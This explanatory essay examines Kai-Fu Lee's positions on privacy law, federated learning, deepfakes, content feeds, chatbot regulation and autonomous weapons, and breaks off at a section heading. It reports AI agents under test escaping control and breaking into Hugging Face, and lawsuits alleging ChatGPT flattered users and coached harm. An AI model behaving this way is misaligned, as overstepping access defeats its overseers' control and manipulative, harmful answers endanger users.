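# Kai-Fu Lee on AI Regulation, Governance and International Cooperation

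## Personal data and privacy in China, Europe and the United States

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist, investor and author who has worked in both the American and Chinese technology industries. He was born in Taiwan, went to school in Tennessee and studied at Columbia. He then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon with a thesis on speech recognition, and worked on AI at Apple. In 1998 he became the first director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and from 2005 to 2009 he ran Google's business in China. He then founded the venture capital firm now called Sinovation Ventures. He became well known outside China through two books, *AI Superpowers* (2018), about the contest between China and Silicon Valley, and *AI 2041* (2021), which alternates short stories by the novelist Chen Qiufan with Lee's essays on the technology. In March 2023 he founded 01.AI, which began by building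 large language models and now mostly builds AI software for businesses.

Lee comments on rules that affect his income. His firm, Sinovation, manages about $3 billion, and a January 2025 profile in The Wire China found many Chinese government bodies among its investors, including the Xiamen Municipal Finance Bureau with roughly $68 million. Its holdings have included the face-recognition company Megvii and the photo app Meitu. At a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations event in New York, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee described another holding, a lending app that takes data from the borrower's phone and decides on a loan in about two seconds. Such a business needs plentiful data and rules that let it collect them. These interests don't make his views on privacy wrong, but his claims about China in particular need checking against accounts from people who have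 no stake there.

The lending app also shows why AI companies want so much data. A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer applies the formula to past loans and adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit the record of who repaid. A model trained on few loans picks up coincidences, which have less effect as more loans are added. Lee told his New York audience that even a phone's battery level correlates slightly with repayment. Distinguishing such a weak correlation from chance requires data on a great many loans.

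Lee estimated that a Chinese company would have three to four times as many users as an American one and three to four times as much data on each, or about ten times the data overall. In a passage from *AI Superpowers* quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), he goes further and writes that past a certain threshold of computing power and talent, "the quantity of data becomes decisive". "Decisive" is a strong word, because additional data brings diminishing returns. In the simplest case, estimating a rate from independent observations, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so ten times the data cuts the error to about a third.

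Generative AI models, which produce text, images, sound or code, are trained more on very large collections of writing and pictures than on records of what users tap. Some developers, including 01.AI, have released open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This matters for privacy because a hospital or bank can run such a model on its own machines and send no data to the developer.

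### The quarrel with GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organizations may collect and use personal data, had been in force for only a few months when Lee spoke in New York. He complained that it treats privacy as something to maximize, when privacy is tied to convenience, safety and social good, and more of one can mean less of another. He called GDPR "too simple a knob". As a cancer patient in remission, he would happily donate all his medical records because research on them helps others, but he did not want photographs of his family shared. His other example was a city full of cameras, which people may call a terrible invasion of privacy, but if the city has a lot of crime, the loss of privacy may make it safer. He said he was not judging which choice was right. Later in the hour he was less careful and called GDPR "obviously the wrong answer",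 useful mainly because its failure would show other governments what to avoid.

Lee's medical example does not fit GDPR very well. The regulation treats health data as a special category that organizations may not process by default, but it allows processing on several grounds, including explicit consent and scientific research. Under GDPR, Lee could donate his scans and still keep his photographs private.

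Lee could fairly complain that asking patients for consent one at a time is slow, and that those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so a model trained on their data may do worse on everyone else. Writing from a legal perspective in *AI transparency without exposure*, Kolpakov says that privacy rules, limits on cross-border transfers and fear of reputational damage together make large pooled datasets hard to assemble, especially in health care and finance. The European Commission conceded part of the point in November 2025, when it proposed GDPR amendments that would make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent.

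A more serious problem with treating the two examples as the same kind of trade-off is that it obscures who makes the decision. Lee decides for himself when he donates his records, but when a city installs cameras, officials decide for everyone who walks past, including people who gain nothing from it. Much of data protection law exists to settle who gets to decide.

### "Techno-utilitarian" China

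*AI Superpowers* calls the Chinese way of settling this question "techno-utilitarian", though the passages that readers quote most use the term to discuss public money and speed. A study guide by SuperSummary quotes Lee's contrast between an American political system that punishes officials for waste in funding new technology and a Chinese "techno-utilitarian approach" that "rewards proactive investment and adoption". The reviewer Bernd Müller quotes the more modest conclusion that this gives China "a certain advantage" in preparing its society and economy for AI. Lee grants that some money is wasted in the process.

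Applied to personal data, the same attitude means letting companies deploy first and repairing the damage afterwards. Two reviewers criticized the book's treatment of this subject. In *Techno Dystopia*, Zhang discusses a scene in a future supermarket where the shopping cart recognizes a customer's face and greets her by name, and objects that Lee never asks how a government with no checks on its power would use the same cameras. Müller, who liked the book, also notes that it passes over surveillance and the ethics of data privacy. On these two readings, Lee's policy may still be defensible, but it isn't utilitarian, because a utilitarian has to weigh harms as well as benefits and Lee leaves out a large class of harms.

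Lee has been fairly consistent about Chinese attitudes to privacy. In 2018 he said that Americans worry more about privacy but that Chinese consumers were starting to ask for it. In *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World*, a public talk at Stanford in December 2025 for the US-Asia Technology Management Center, he said that Chinese users "are concerned but not as concerned." He described a loop in which users readily try new apps, the apps record what they do, and the product improves and attracts more users. He credited the rise of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to this loop. He also narrowed his earlier claim about data, saying that the United States may have more usable material than China for training large language models and that China's advantage lies in records of behavior inside apps.

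Outside observers mostly support the narrower version of the claim. The experts interviewed for *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) saw fewer obstacles to collecting personal data in China than elsewhere, but called the data "not very diverse" and of fairly low quality. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, found that Chinese companies had deep data on each person but often trailed American companies in data quality and diversity.

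It is less clear whether those habits show consent. Lee observed in 2018 that people in China use their phones for payments, meals, taxis and taxes, and someone who objects to an app's data collection then has to give up much of ordinary life. Habits can also change. The Star Tribune's 2018 review of *AI Superpowers* objected that Lee had not considered what people would demand as they grew wealthier.

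### The 2019 prediction

At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2019, Lee said that China had an edge in privacy protection, according to *China ahead of US, EU in AI and data privacy, expert says* (Cheng, 2019), a report for the state-owned China Daily. He said that Facebook's data problem would not occur in China because the country, unlike the EU under GDPR, severely punishes the illegal transfer or sale of data. He also said that GDPR was slowing AI down without solving "the root problem".

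In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a personality-quiz app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and its developer passed the data to a political consultancy. The United States had no general federal privacy statute that covered the case.

Lee was right about China's criminal law, which allows up to seven years in prison for selling or illegally providing personal information. But he understated Europe's penalties, since GDPR permits fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover and lets member states add criminal penalties. A ban on selling data also covers only one of the ways people lose control of it.

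In 2018 Lee predicted that other countries would look at Europe and say "let's not do that". In 2021 China, where he works, passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which closely resembles GDPR in structure. It requires consent or another listed ground for processing personal data, and separate consent for sensitive data such as face scans and health records. It also gives people rights to see, correct and delete the data companies hold on them, and sets fines of up to 5 percent of annual turnover.

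China's personal data law also has substance. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European AI ethics, records a common view that China's personal data rules are the most comprehensive in Asia. Regulators' 2023 draft rules on generative AI made service providers responsible for personal information and required consent before such information went into training data. *A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023) finds that the final rules, for services offered to the public, kept most of this. But Parasol argues in *AI Development and the 'Fuzzy Logic' of Chinese Cyber Security* that vague wording in the earlier Cyber Security Law let regulators apply its privacy provisions selectively. Selective enforcement gives companies reason to fear the regulator, but their users still cannot count on the rules being applied.

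In mid-2022 an anonymous seller on a hackers' forum offered what the seller described as Shanghai police records on a billion people. Reporters called people named in a sample, and several confirmed that the details were correct. Nobody has publicly established how much data was taken. Lee could reply that this was theft from a police database, whereas Facebook had let an outside developer take its users' data, and on that narrow reading his prediction holds. But the leak weakens the broader claim that China had an edge in protecting privacy. That claim rested on deterrence, which works on identifiable companies but does very little against an anonymous thief or an administrator who leaves a database open.

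Nor does a law against selling data say anything about the state. The National Endowment for Democracy's *China Emerging Technologies Report* (2025) concludes that Chinese laws effectively guarantee the authorities access to data from commercial products such as virtual-reality headsets and brain-computer interfaces. The Endowment is funded by the US Congress and is no neutral party, but data also move the other way. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* cites research in which government data, some of it from surveillance, measurably raised the number of commercial AI products from the private firms that received it, and describes the practice as a form of industrial subsidy. A comparison of privacy in China and Europe that counts only what companies do to their customers leaves out the half on which the two differ most. (GDPR does not bind national security agencies either.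 European courts, though, can and do rule against governments.)

Lee has answered questions about this briefly. In New York in 2018, Liz Economy, a China scholar, asked whether he worried about AI as a tool of repression and whether he discussed limits with Chinese officials. He did not answer the first question and said that no government consulted him on anything. Three years later, the introduction to *AI 2041* cited his experience "as an adviser to governments on AI strategy". In a 2019 Frontline documentary quoted by The Wire China, he called the balance between a safe environment and individual rights "a tricky issue, for every country". Xiao Qiang, who studies the Chinese internet at Berkeley, told The Wire China that Lee's investments made him "a player in Chinese digital authoritarianism". That verdict is harsh, since most of the more than 400 companies Lee has invested in have nothing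 to do with policing, but Xiao had one of them, Megvii, in mind. In 2021 the US Treasury barred American investment in Megvii, accusing it of helping to repress the Uyghurs. Megvii denied the accusation and, according to The Wire China, has since been removed from the Treasury's list.

### The Megvii remark

Megvii was also involved the one time Lee's own remarks about data got him into trouble in China. At a technology forum in Beijing on September 12, 2020, he said Sinovation had helped the young company find partners, including Meitu and Ant, the payments group that grew out of Alibaba. Mo and Han (2020), in *Kai-Fu Lee's Remarks Set Off Firestorm Over Facial Recognition*, report that he said Megvii collected face data from these partners. The Global Times' *Companies 'must be open' about personal data collection* reports that he said he helped Megvii obtain the data.

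Ant denied the claim the same day. According to China Banking News, Ant said it had never given Megvii any face data, had only licensed Megvii's recognition software and run it independently, and had never dealt with Lee on the matter. Megvii said it had "not actively collected any personal data from end users". Lee apologized on the social network Weibo for a "verbal error". He wrote that, as he understood it, the data had always stayed on the clients' own servers and nobody had shared or transmitted any. Sinovation called the original remark oversimplified.

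Lee's original remark had face data going to Megvii, whereas the correction had software going to Ant and Meitu. Under the law that Lee had praised eighteen months earlier, that could be the difference between a crime and an ordinary license. Everyone who supplied the corrected version had reason to prefer it, because Ant was preparing a share offering that was expected to value it at around $200 billion, and Sinovation had invested in both Megvii and Meitu. But Ant's account is specific and describes a common way of licensing recognition software, and Lee may well have confused who held what while telling a success story on stage. The public evidence does not show which version is correct.

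One sentence about face data in a speech about startups was enough to force statements from three companies and an apology within days. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chinese public does not care much about privacy.

### Keeping the data at home

The arrangement in Lee's correction, where the data stay in place and the software moves, is close to the remedy he has recommended since 2019. He generally holds that technology is the best check on technology, and for privacy he recommends "privacy computing", a family of methods for learning from data without seeing them. In his summary of *AI 2041*, Lee wrote that society should invest in these methods "rather than preventing companies from using user data", and that one of them, federated learning, "allows us to have our cake and eat it too". He acknowledged that some regulation would also be needed. The ninth chapter of Lee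 and Chen's *AI 2041* discusses GDPR alongside federated learning and a second method, the trusted execution environment. Lee also has a commercial interest in this approach. Cheng reports that Sinovation was looking into federated learning in 2019, and Lee told his Stanford audience that 01.AI's engineers keep customers' data on the customers' own sites.

Federated learning trains one model across several holders of data. Suppose three hospitals with 100, 100 and 200 patients want a shared model. A coordinating server sends each of them the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns only the adjusted parameters. Say that for one parameter the hospitals arrive at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The server weights each value by the number of patients behind it:

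(100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.6) ÷ 400 = 180 ÷ 400 = 0.45

A plain average would give 0.40, which gives too little weight to the largest hospital's patients. The server sends 0.45 back, the hospitals train again from there, and the process repeats until the model stops improving. No patient record leaves its hospital. Google began testing the method on Android keyboards in 2017, Fortune (2018) reported. I-Connect007's *New AI Technology Protects Privacy in Healthcare Settings* describes a study in which researchers at Imperial College London and the Technical University of Munich trained a medical model across hospitals in the same way.

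The updates can still reveal information about patients. A very simple model might have two parameters, one that multiplies the patient's age and one constant. The usual training step changes each parameter in proportion to the model's error times the input, and the input for the constant is always 1. If a hospital trains on a single patient and reports changes of 1.40 for the age parameter and 0.02 for the constant, anyone who sees both numbers can divide the first by the second and learn that the patient is 70. Averaging over a hundred patients makes individual details harder to recover, though a rare disease or an unusual combination of traits may still be detectable.

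A protocol can hide the separate updates from the server and reveal only the total, but participants can still work together to uncover another participant's update. If the first two hospitals share their contributions of 20 and 40, they can subtract them from the total of 180 to find that the third contributed 120. Dividing 120 by the third hospital's 200 patients recovers the original 0.6.

Other methods can address some of these weaknesses. Differential privacy adds random noise, calibrated so that removing any one person's record changes the probability of any given result by no more than a fixed factor. If the hospitals shift their values by +0.03, −0.02 and +0.01, the average comes out at 0.4575 instead of 0.45. The error is small here, but stronger protection needs more noise, which reduces accuracy further. Homomorphic encryption, as Lauter explains in *Private AI*, lets a remote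 computer work on encrypted data without decrypting them. It is slow because arithmetic on encrypted numbers takes far more computation. The trusted execution environment in Lee's chapter is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, though its users have to trust the chip's maker. TII's survey *Privacy and Security Foundations for training scalable decentralized AI* (2025) covers it alongside differential privacy.

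Data protection law still applies. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records is processing personal data even if nothing leaves the hospital. Under GDPR, it must have a legal basis, tell patients what it is doing, keep the records secure, and work out how a deletion request applies to a model already trained on the patient's record. If someone could reasonably trace a model update back to a person, the update is also personal data.

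Methods of this kind also protect only against exposure, and a model can harm people without exposing their data. The best statement of this objection is in *AI 2041* itself. In its opening story, a Mumbai family gives an insurer access to its data in return for lower premiums. The insurer promises to use federated learning and to give third parties no access, but the teenage daughter compares this to a farmer reassuring a turkey "a week before Thanksgiving". No data leaks, but the system infers that she likes a classmate whom others take for a Dalit, a member of the caste once called untouchable, and the family's premium rises as she pursues him.

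Companies may not adopt these methods voluntarily. In *Can federated learning solve AI's data privacy problem?*, a legal analysis, Chik and Gamper (2024) conclude that federated learning can help organizations comply with GDPR, but doubt that it will spread far enough to free up much more training data unless policymakers and regulators support it. A company that already has everyone's records on its own servers gains little by moving to a slower and more complicated method. Yu Han, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told AI Singapore, the country's national AI program, that the field began turning to federated learning when GDPR and similar laws stopped companies from freely using the data they collected. By his account, the regulation that Lee called the wrong answer helped create demand for the technology Lee prefers. GDPR was not the only cause, since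 Google's keyboard tests started a year before it took effect.

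## Deepfakes, content feeds and chatbots

Lee prefers technical remedies for much more than privacy. In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked him whether AI would require much more paternalistic government. Lee answered, in GZERO Media's *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, that regulation is "clearly needed", because money tempts companies and some people will use AI for bad purposes. But he thought more technology had historically been the best way to control a technology. His examples were circuit breakers, which engineers invented to protect people from electrocution, and antivirus software, which stopped the viruses that computers caught from the internet. He said technical work was already under way on bad content, manipulation, bias and the loss of personal data.

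Lee's antivirus example supports him better than his circuit breaker example. Circuit breakers spread largely because building codes require them in new wiring. Antivirus software spread mostly without a law, because the people who bought it were protecting their own computers. But a deepfake (audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered to pass for a real recording) usually harms someone other than the owner of the website that carries it, so the owner has less reason to pay for a defense.

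### Deepfakes

The second story in *AI 2041* takes place in a future where people can no longer tell real videos from fake ones by eye. principus.si's *AI 2041, Ten Vision for our Future*, a set of reader's notes, summarizes Lee's explanation of the technology. A forger network produces images, and a detective network compares them with real ones and tries to pick out the fakes. Each improves by training against the other. If the detective sees as many fakes as real images, its best estimate of the chance that a given image is real is

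p(real) ÷ (p(real) + p(fake))

where the two terms are how likely that image is to turn up among real images and among the forger's. Once the forger matches the real images perfectly, the terms are equal and the detective can only guess, at 50 percent. Many newer generators use other methods, but a forger can still run fakes past a public detector and keep the ones that pass.

Lee described deepfake detection as an arms race in an interview with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. In ITU's *2041 envisioned*, he proposed building deepfake scanners, similar to virus scanners, into all websites, and wanted governments, hospitals and major news organizations to take particular care with what users upload. He admitted that some fakes would still get through and said "We need to get used to it."

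False alarms are a bigger problem than Lee acknowledged. Suppose a site receives a million uploads a day, of which 1,000 are malicious deepfakes, and its scanner catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everything else. The scanner would flag 950 malicious deepfakes and 9,990 harmless files, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Antivirus software limits this problem partly by matching files against a list of known viruses, but a newly made deepfake would not be on such a list.

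A scanner also cannot detect whether the person shown has agreed. Lee told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that he was training a version of himself that would "talk like me, look like me, and think like me", and offered to have it give his next talk there. Software that reliably detected synthetic video would flag that talk too. Websites that scan uploads would also miss live fakes on video calls, because nothing is uploaded. The University at Buffalo (2026) published a forecast that deepfakes would move toward real-time synthesis and evade detection more easily.

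Lee's second proposal to the ITU was to authenticate a recording when the camera makes it. He thought this might make the content "impossible to modify as a deepfake", but he expected upgrading every camera and phone to take 20 years. The main version of this idea today is the content credential, built on an open standard called C2PA. The camera computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

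This makes tampering detectable, which is less than Lee hoped for. Anyone can still alter a picture and strip out its credential, and a camera that films a fake on a screen will attach a valid credential to the recording. A missing credential is also very weak evidence of tampering while most devices don't create them. Leica put the feature into a camera in 2023, and Google added it to the Pixel 10 phone in 2025. A California law will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer it from 2028. People replace phones every few years, so the hardware may spread sooner than Lee's 20 years, but websites and apps also have to keep the credentials and show them to users.

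Fortune (2025) reported that the New York state legislator Alex Bores wanted to base deepfake policy on cryptographic authentication, but also thought laws against specific harmful uses were vital. In supporting such laws, he went further than Lee, whose two proposals in the ITU interview were both technical.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on labels. China acted before Lee made his proposals. Commercial Integrator's *California and China Have Made Undocumented Deepfake Videos Illegal* (2019) describes a Chinese rule against publishing deepfakes without disclosing that they are artificial. Since September 2025, China has also required AI services to put a visible label on realistic synthetic content and a hidden one in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it or detect other signs of AI. This is close to the scanning Lee asked for, except that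 the state requires platforms to do it.

The EU has required labels on authentic-looking synthetic content since August 2, 2026, according to Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). The rule applies to companies that make AI systems and to those that use them. Chatbots must also make clear to users that they are AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026).

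American law is much patchier. California passed two deepfake laws in 2019, one on elections and one on pornography, and the law firm DWT (2019) noted that free-speech advocates were already questioning them. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs anti-deepfake laws* (Meyer, 2024) describes a later package, but in 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the new election laws. One would have made large platforms block deceptive election content, and the judge held that it conflicted with the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what users post. Lee's plan for scanners on all websites would run into the same statute if a state tried to impose it. A narrower federal law has, since May 2026, required platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

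Labels work only on people who notice them. In *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, Pfefferkorn describes how the television host Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that carried a prominent AI label. Labels also depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the fake, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer can often turn off the code that adds the mark. This is awkward for Lee, whose company 01.AI has released open models.

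### Content feeds

Bremmer spoke to Lee in the week of the Facebook leaks, which included the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Lee attributed the problem to software designed to maximize viewing time. A feed on YouTube, TikTok or Facebook predicts what will keep each person watching, because the company sells advertising against that time. People may watch something because they want it, or because it is disgusting or appeals to "some dark part of us", but the minutes they spend are counted the same way. Lee calls the result a "misalignment of interest".

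Suppose a cooking lesson holds a viewer for three minutes and a street fight for five, and the viewer would later rate them 8 and 2 out of 10. A feed that maximizes minutes shows the fight. *AI 2041* suggests giving AI more complex goals. In this example, the feed could maximize minutes plus w times the rating, where w is the weight given to the rating. It would then show the cooking lesson if 3 + 8w is more than 5 + 2w, which is true when w is above one third. But the company loses two minutes of advertising each time the feed shows the lesson instead of the fight, so it has a reason to keep w low. Lee told Bremmer that companies with shareholders and quarterly targets "can't help but" carry on, and that something has to push them to change.

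One of Lee's suggestions was an AI audit, in which the government or an independent body would inspect a company's system against stated rules. He modeled it on US Internal Revenue Service tax audits. The government cannot afford to inspect everyone, but inspecting a small percentage might deter the rest. Bremmer objected that a tax auditor checks whether someone has paid what the law requires, and no such baseline exists for what an AI system does to its users.

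Lee replied that governments would have to define some things as unacceptable, such as knowingly building a biased system or knowingly allowing too much fake news. Bremmer pointed out that what one person considers disinformation, another considers opinion. Lee answered that the rules could start with fake news so obvious that "99.9% of you would agree" and need not settle every borderline case.

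This is a reasonable way to begin a rule about false content, and plenty of law starts from clear cases. But it doesn't address the problem Lee had just described. A feed of genuine videos can still make someone miserable or keep a teenager up until three in the morning, and 99.9 percent of people wouldn't agree on how much of that is too much. The word "knowingly" also makes a rule hard to enforce, since proof that a company knew is usually in internal documents like the ones that had just leaked from Facebook.

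China set a baseline a few months later. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid systems that lead users into addiction and require companies to let users turn off personalized recommendations. They also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, so they serve political control as well as protecting users. Bremmer's worry about who defines disinformation fully applies there.

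How much deterrence an audit provides depends on the penalty. As an illustration, suppose inspectors choose 2 percent of companies at random and always find a violation where one exists. A company that gains G from breaking a rule and faces a fine F has an expected cost of 0.02 × F. Breaking the rule stops paying only when

0.02 × F > G, or F > 50 × G

A company that makes $10 million from the violation would have to face a fine of more than $500 million. If inspectors find only half of the violations, the fine has to be more than 100 times the gain. Lee's plan would need smaller fines, because he wanted the government to audit companies it had reason to suspect. If suspicion raises an offender's chance of an audit to 20 percent, a fine of a little over five times the gain is enough.

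The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than sampling by requiring an independent annual audit of every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only a few companies run the feeds that most people use, which casts doubt on Lee's assumption that auditing everyone would cost too much. But the platforms choose and pay their auditors, which weakens the audits, and the maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. If a violation earns profit worth 1 percent of turnover, that fine deters it only when the chance of being fined is above one in six.

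He also proposed an independent watchdog that would run standardized tests and publish each company's results every month, so that bad scores would damage its brand. In 2024 he recalled that outside watchdogs had tracked the relevance of Google's search results while he worked there. Google had a commercial reason to improve relevance, because better results brought people back. A low score would also hurt the image of a company whose feed makes money by holding attention, but that company would have a reason to game the test instead of improving the feed.

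Lee's preferred remedy was a paid product that would choose content by whether it made users happier or more knowledgeable. He called this the Netflix model, as opposed to the Facebook model, and expected a company to build it before any government did. A subscription service doesn't earn money directly from each extra minute of use, but it still needs customers to renew, and people tend to renew what they use most. People who can't afford the fee would also stay with the advertising version.

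ChatGPT, which earns much of its revenue from subscriptions, has drawn similar accusations. Texas alleges it is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. No court has ruled on the claim. OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

### Chatbots and existing law

In 2023 Lee told TIME that "a lot more needs to be done" to prepare for powerful AI, which people might use to create weapons or to manipulate others for profit. When asked at the Economic Club of New York in February 2024 whether he was optimistic about self-regulation, he said "No", arguing that greed would drive companies to do things and then rationalize them, as it had in social media.

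Lee wanted governments to begin with the laws they already had, such as those against fraud and false advertising, which he called the "lowest hanging fruit". Next, he wanted them to hold AI companies to their promises to regulate themselves, by telling each company how they would measure it and what would happen if it failed. He advised governments against inventing a new way to regulate generative AI because they probably could not understand it deeply enough, and added that if an easy way existed, "one of us in AI would have come up with it".

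That last argument is weak because, as his own remark about greed implies, people who build AI have little reason to design rules that would bind them. Regulators also don't need to understand every part of a system to set limits on what it does, and the measured self-regulation he recommended works the same way. His company also had an interest here, since a licensing regime would cost a startup like 01.AI proportionally more than it would cost Google, while fraud law costs an honest startup almost nothing in advance. But mandatory measurement would apply to 01.AI too, so his advice was not simply self-serving.

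American states have since tried the first part of his plan. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people toward suicide or violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds the claim that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused that trust. Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and continues to improve them.

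These cases fit Lee's advice closely. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company deceived people about safety. To bring such a claim, a state has to show that the company gave a misleading picture of its product, but it doesn't have to prove exactly how the model works. The states had also used these laws against social media companies. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures, in a settlement that ended a trial over teenage addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. The payment is about 9 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, more than the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act.

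But 42 attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, and a child who was twelve then was fifteen by the time of the settlement. The safety measures bind only Meta. A deception claim also depends on what a company has told the public, so the state has less basis for a claim against a developer that promises little. Many consumer laws also prohibit unfair practices, which partly closes that gap, but unfairness is often harder to prove.

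California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, tests how far existing law applies to AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general unfair competition statute and public nuisance, a doctrine far older than computers. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept such tests under strict control, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the court accepts this, existing law will cover even an accident inside a developer's research program. But Lee wanted existing laws to "prevent catastrophes", and the suit came four months after the attack.

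California, Illinois and New York now require leading AI developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). In California, large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the state can penalize them for not following those frameworks. This is close to Lee's idea of self-regulation with consequences, but the California law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

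China went further. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes a Chinese system that has grown in stages since 2022 and includes filing, assessment and technical standards. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. 01.AI, which Lee founded, was therefore already working under an AI-specific regime when he told New Yorkers that governments should not try to invent one.

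Two weeks after his talk, a Chinese standards committee published a test much like his second proposal. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The test shows that a government can set measurable targets without understanding how a model works internally. But unacceptable answers include ones that challenge the political system, so a high score partly measures censorship. Lee did not discuss who should choose what to measure.

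The European Commission disagrees with him most directly. Its *AI Act* calls existing legislation "insufficient" for the challenges of AI, because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision. The Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and, from December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It sets stricter duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. Discrimination law already protects a rejected job applicant, but she may be unable to use it without evidence of how the software ranked her. The Act's record-keeping duties help create that evidence.

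Those duties have also been delayed, which lends Lee's doubts some support. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that a 2026 revision postponed some of the Act's requirements, including those for hiring software. Until they apply, the applicant has to rely mostly on existing laws.

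## Autonomous weapons

Lee wants much firmer action on military AI than on privacy or chatbots, but the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes. An autonomous weapon searches for, selects and attacks a target without a human decision at the time. Lee's essay *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (2021), adapted from *AI 2041*, appeared in The Atlantic on the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Lee describes autonomous weapons as the third revolution, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. He asks what would happen if terrorists no longer needed suicide bombers, and he calls autonomous weapons the AI application that "most clearly and deeply conflicts with our morals".

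### The $1,000 drone

Lee's example of an autonomous weapon already in use is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that flies to an area, hunts for specific targets and destroys them with an explosive warhead. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, so it attacks equipment, while Lee's definition is about killing people. The short film *Slaughterbots*, which he also cites, is closer to his real worry. In it, bird-sized drones find a particular person and fire a small charge through the skull. He writes that one such drone nearly killed the president of Venezuela in 2018, and that an experienced hobbyist could build one for less than $1,000.

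The Venezuelan attack is a poor example of autonomous weapons because no public evidence shows that the drones found or recognized President Nicolás Maduro by themselves. On August 4, 2018, at least two drones carrying explosives blew up near a ceremony in Caracas where Maduro was speaking. Eight or nine people were hurt and nobody died. The government called it an assassination attempt, which others dispute. The drones were DJI M600s, commercial drones for carrying film cameras. An M600 weighs about 10 kilograms, costs about $5,000, and can be steered by remote control or sent along a preset route. Lee had a better example available in Libya. A UN panel reported in March 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters there, though the panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets.

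Lee says that a swarm of 10,000 drones, which would cost $10 million at $1,000 each, could "wipe out half a city". His number is far too low for a city. Each drone in the film kills one person, so 10,000 of them could kill at most half the people in a town of 20,000. Killing half the people in a city of a million would take 500,000 drones and $500 million, even if none missed. If only one in ten reached its target, the cost would be $5 billion, or $10,000 per death. That is still very little compared with the price of a cruise missile, which can be more than a million dollars. Larger charges could bring down buildings, but they need larger and more expensive drones.

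### The case against them

Lee grants that autonomous weapons have benefits but thinks the drawbacks far outweigh them. Machines could fight in place of soldiers, and a responsible military could use them to avoid hitting civilians and its own troops, much as a car can brake for its driver. The weapons could also defend people against assassins.

Lee's main objection is that nearly all ethical and religious systems require strong justification for taking a life, and a machine cannot give one. He also argues that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to the killer, since few people are willing to die for a cause and an attacker with a drone doesn't have to. The same is true of remotely piloted drones.

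Lee's point about accountability concerns autonomy more directly. The rules for who answers for a soldier's mistake are well established, but it is unclear who answers for a machine's, and Lee fears that aggressors will use this confusion to escape blame. A court could reasonably hold the commander who launched the weapon responsible, but this is harder if the commander could not have predicted what the weapon would do.

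Lee also warns that autonomous weapons could find people by their faces, gait or phone signals, and be used to murder one person or commit genocide. A small group could kill hundreds of thousands of people with autonomous drones, whereas doing so with piloted drones would take a great many willing pilots, some of whom might refuse or reveal the plan.

His last objection is speed. AI lacks common sense and cannot fully understand the consequences of what it does, so machines that respond to each other quickly could turn a small clash into a large war, possibly a nuclear one. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, shares this worry. He told 80,000 Hours that a "flash war" could start in the same way as a stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices collapse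 before anyone can step in.

### Why deterrence might fail

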